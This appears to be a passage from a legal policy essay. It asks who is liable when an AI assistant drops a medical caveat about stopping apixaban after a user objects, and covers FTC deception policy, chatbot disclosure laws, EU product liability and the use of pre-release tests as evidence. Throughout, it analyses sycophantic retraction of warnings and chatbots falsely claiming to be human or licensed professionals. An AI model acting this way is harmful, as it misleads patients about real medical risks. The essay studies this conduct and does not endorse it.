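A retraction fits neither category neatly. Nobody at the company decided that the assistant should reassure people who stop blood thinners, so the first retractions after a release look more like a technical fault. But the tendency comes partly from how the company chose to train the model. If a company learned that rewarding user approval made its model drop medical warnings, and kept the reward because it brought people back, the FTC could argue that the company was steering answers toward approval and away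 from accuracy. The FTC would not have to prove a bad motive. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official who criticizes much of the proposal, agrees in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that motive is irrelevant to deception and that fine print doesn't cure a prominent contrary impression.

The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. The agency announced it after a 2-0 vote, took comments until July 31 and described a final policy as still to come (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. Even a final version would only explain how the commission interprets existing law and would not bind a court.

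### Objections to the proposal

The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the policy. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argue that it would make a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. They compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed slant to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also argue that no neutral version of a language model exists to serve as a baseline, because developers have to make choices about a model's behavior before it is useful at all.

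Szóka and colleagues at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue more narrowly that the FTC may police commercial speech, and that most of what a chatbot writes isn't commercial. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because he would have had to judge the news itself. Szóka and colleagues also regard most of the marketing the FTC quotes, such as xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", as puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody can prove false.

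Both objections are strong in a dispute about political slant but weaker for a warning about apixaban, where a court can compare the reply with the drug's label. TechFreedom's own examples show where the line might fall. In *Rodale Press* (1967), the FTC acted against advertisements promising that a health encyclopedia would give readers the answer to any health problem. Szóka and colleagues accept that similar claims by an AI service might justify a case. In a 2020 case about a diabetes book, a federal judge declined to decide whether the book's medical theories had enough scientific support, but found that the publisher had falsely advertised them as scientifically proven to reverse the disease in 28 days.

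By that reasoning, the FTC could challenge an advertisement promising that an assistant always warns users about dangerous decisions. It would have much more trouble challenging an assistant's statement to a user that "you will probably be fine", unless the company had some financial interest in that answer.

The FTC concluded that people accept AI answers more than 90% of the time, based on an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked important facts. Two critics, Sayyed and TechFreedom, object that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they expect the system to aim for. They are right about deception law, but in an injury case the user has to prove reliance, so the figure would be more relevant there, though still very indirect.

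A company that trains its assistant to stand firm might worry instead that users will accuse it of steering them away from their objectives. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal does this just as much as a politically adjusted answer. The FTC exempts some refusals in a footnote without explaining why. A user who only wants to hear that stopping is fine could make the same complaint about a firm caveat. That complaint shouldn't succeed, since the FTC's premise is that people expect accurate answers, and the caveat is accurate.

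The last dispute is over what the government can make companies disclose. Under Supreme Court precedent, it can generally require commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that an announcement of a company's supposed ideology is neither factual nor uncontroversial. They are more open to companies publishing a model's system prompt or benchmark results. But they think today's benchmarks are too flawed to make mandatory, and would first use them to check claims that companies already make. A statement such as "in our tests, this model kept 60% of its medical warnings after five objections" would be that kind of factual disclosure, and far more informative to users than "AI can make mistakes".

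### Laws that require a notice

Several legislatures have required chatbot notices, mostly to remind people that they aren't talking to a person. The table compares four of these laws.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it forbid the chatbot to contradict the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A clear notice that a companion chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person could be misled | Not expressly |
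| New York's AI companion law | A notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours | Not expressly |
| California AB 489 | No suggestion that a licensed health professional is giving the AI's advice | Yes, for claims about licenses |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | A design that informs people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Not expressly |

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the company must give clear notice that it isn't. For users it knows are minors, the company must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. The law does not address what happens if a character shows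 the notice and then insists that it is a real person. But that denial makes a reasonable person more likely to be misled, so a user could argue that the earlier notice was no longer clear enough.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. The start-of-conversation notice is required only once a day, so a chatbot could show it at 9 a.m., claim to be human at 10 a.m., and not have to show another notice until noon. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

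AB 489 is the exception because it regulates claims about who is giving the advice instead of requiring a notice. It applies to an AI system's "advertising or functionality", which seems broad enough to cover what a chatbot writes about itself. An assistant that told the apixaban user it was a registered pharmacist would probably break this law, whatever notice was on the screen. Telling the user "You will probably be fine" would not break it, because that statement doesn't claim anything about who is giving the advice.

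Article 50 has applied since August 2026 and requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. A regulator might argue that a system which later denies being an AI was never designed to inform people properly, but the text doesn't settle this. European consumer law may be a better tool, since the German court in the Aesthetify case used a ban on misleading commercial acts to stop a chatbot's false claims.

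None of these laws would have preserved the caveat about apixaban. They mostly concern what the chatbot is, not the kind of risk to the user that the caveat described. The retraction also took about a minute, far less than the three hours between reminders.

Compliance wouldn't protect the company much either. SB 243 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, and Article 50 preserves other transparency obligations. Under the general American rule, stated in the third *Restatement* of product liability law, a court should consider compliance with a safety statute but can still find the product defective. Parke, Davis lost in *Stevens* despite using the FDA's warning, and the cigarette companies' defense in *Cipollone* depended on a clause that Congress had written for cigarettes. The FTC argues that federal law preempts state laws requiring AI companies to deceive people, but a law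 that requires a truthful notice doesn't require deception.

### Europe's new product liability directive

The European Union is replacing its 1985 rules on defective products with a directive that covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

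Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its labeling and instructions, its foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning after its release. This is close to judging the notice and the conversation together. A recital, which helps courts interpret the directive, adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also can't exclude liability by contract, so a clause putting all use at the user's "sole risk" would not defeat a claim under the directive.

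The main difficulty is another recital, which excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's highest court drew a similar line in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A columnist had recommended covering aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

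An AI company would argue that "you will probably be fine" is information, like the horseradish column. The user could answer that a newspaper only carries a columnist's advice, whereas the software produces the reply, and that a tendency to drop warnings is a fault in the software. I think the user has the better argument, but no court appears to have decided the question. The model's release date may also matter, because a model released in November 2026 could remain under the old directive, which doesn't mention software, while a new model released in January 2027 would fall under the new directive.

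### When a company's own tests become evidence

Suppose the company had tested its assistant before release and found that it withdrew sound medical caveats in 40% of conversations where users objected. That result would be strong evidence that retractions were foreseeable. Showing that injuries were also foreseeable would require more, but often not much more.

The usage figures in this example are invented. Each month, 10,000 people ask the assistant about stopping a blood thinner, and 2,000 of them object to the caveat. The assistant retracts it for 40% of those who object, or 800 people. Suppose a quarter of them, 200 people, stop taking the tablets as a result. The apixaban trial, taken at face value, suggests that stopping leads to about two extra strokes or similar clots per 1,000 people within a month. For 200 people a month, that is 0.4 extra cases a month, or about five a year.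 The company could therefore foresee that some users would be hurt, even though it couldn't know which ones.

Lawyers may therefore worry, with some reason, that careful testing for retractions creates evidence for the other side that a company would not have to hand over if it never tested. In the 1981 California case about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind, Ford's own crash tests helped justify $3.5 million in punitive damages.

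But not knowing about the risk is a poor defense. Under California's strict liability rule, the risk only has to have been knowable, and researchers have published several studies of models yielding to users. American courts have also long expected manufacturers to test their products and to know what an expert would know about them. A company that didn't look for the problem could face the same claim without being able to show that it had tried to fix it.

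In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a shipping company withhold its safety committee's minutes from an injured crew member. The court reasoned that companies have strong reasons to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits, and would rarely stop just because an opponent in court might see the results. This seems right for large AI developers, which also test their models to satisfy customers and regulators. It may be less true of a narrow test for one embarrassing failure, which a company could quietly skip.

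The rules of evidence already remove part of a company's disincentive to retrain a model after an injury. In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a later repair, such as retraining, to prove that the product was defective or needed a warning. Many courts will still admit the tests that led to the change.

The best protection would be for courts to look at what a company did with its test results. A 40% retraction rate doesn't by itself prove negligence, because the available fix might have made the model ignore surgeons' instructions. A company would have a real defense if it measured both failures, tried to reduce them and recorded why it chose one version over another, but not if it found the same 40% and released the model unchanged with only a notice that AI can make mistakes.

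### Would this lead to too many warnings?

Companies can object that stricter rules would bury the important warnings under trivial ones. A defense lawyer who writes as "Bexis" on the *Drug and Device Law* blog has collected dozens of court decisions and official statements that make this point. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court wrote, "The inclusion of each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item." In 1993, the FDA told makers of home medical devices that too many warnings can have the same effect as none, because readers stop paying attention.

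One patient argued that a drug label should have described rashes as an early sign of a serious skin reaction. Judge Posner answered in 2010 that the label would then have to cover every other serious disease the drug might cause, along with the symptoms of the rare ones, and would become useless. The California Supreme Court has added that even a true warning about a remote danger can hurt people. In the apixaban user's case, an assistant that responded to the bruising with a long list of possible bleeding problems might frighten them into stopping the tablets.

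This is a good argument against putting a disclaimer on every answer, and perhaps against reminders every three hours, but a weak reason to let an assistant take back a warning it has already given. The apixaban user needs the assistant to keep to its first warning, not to add a second. That might take a single sentence in the next reply. Consistency may also allow fewer warnings, because people have more reason to heed a warning if the assistant doesn't abandon it whenever someone objects.

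A rule that punished only contradictions could lead companies to drop warnings, since an assistant that never gives a warning can't contradict one. Medical disclaimers had already fallen to about 1% of answers by 2025. To avoid encouraging this, courts would have to treat an assistant's silence about a serious danger at least as severely as a warning it gave and then contradicted.
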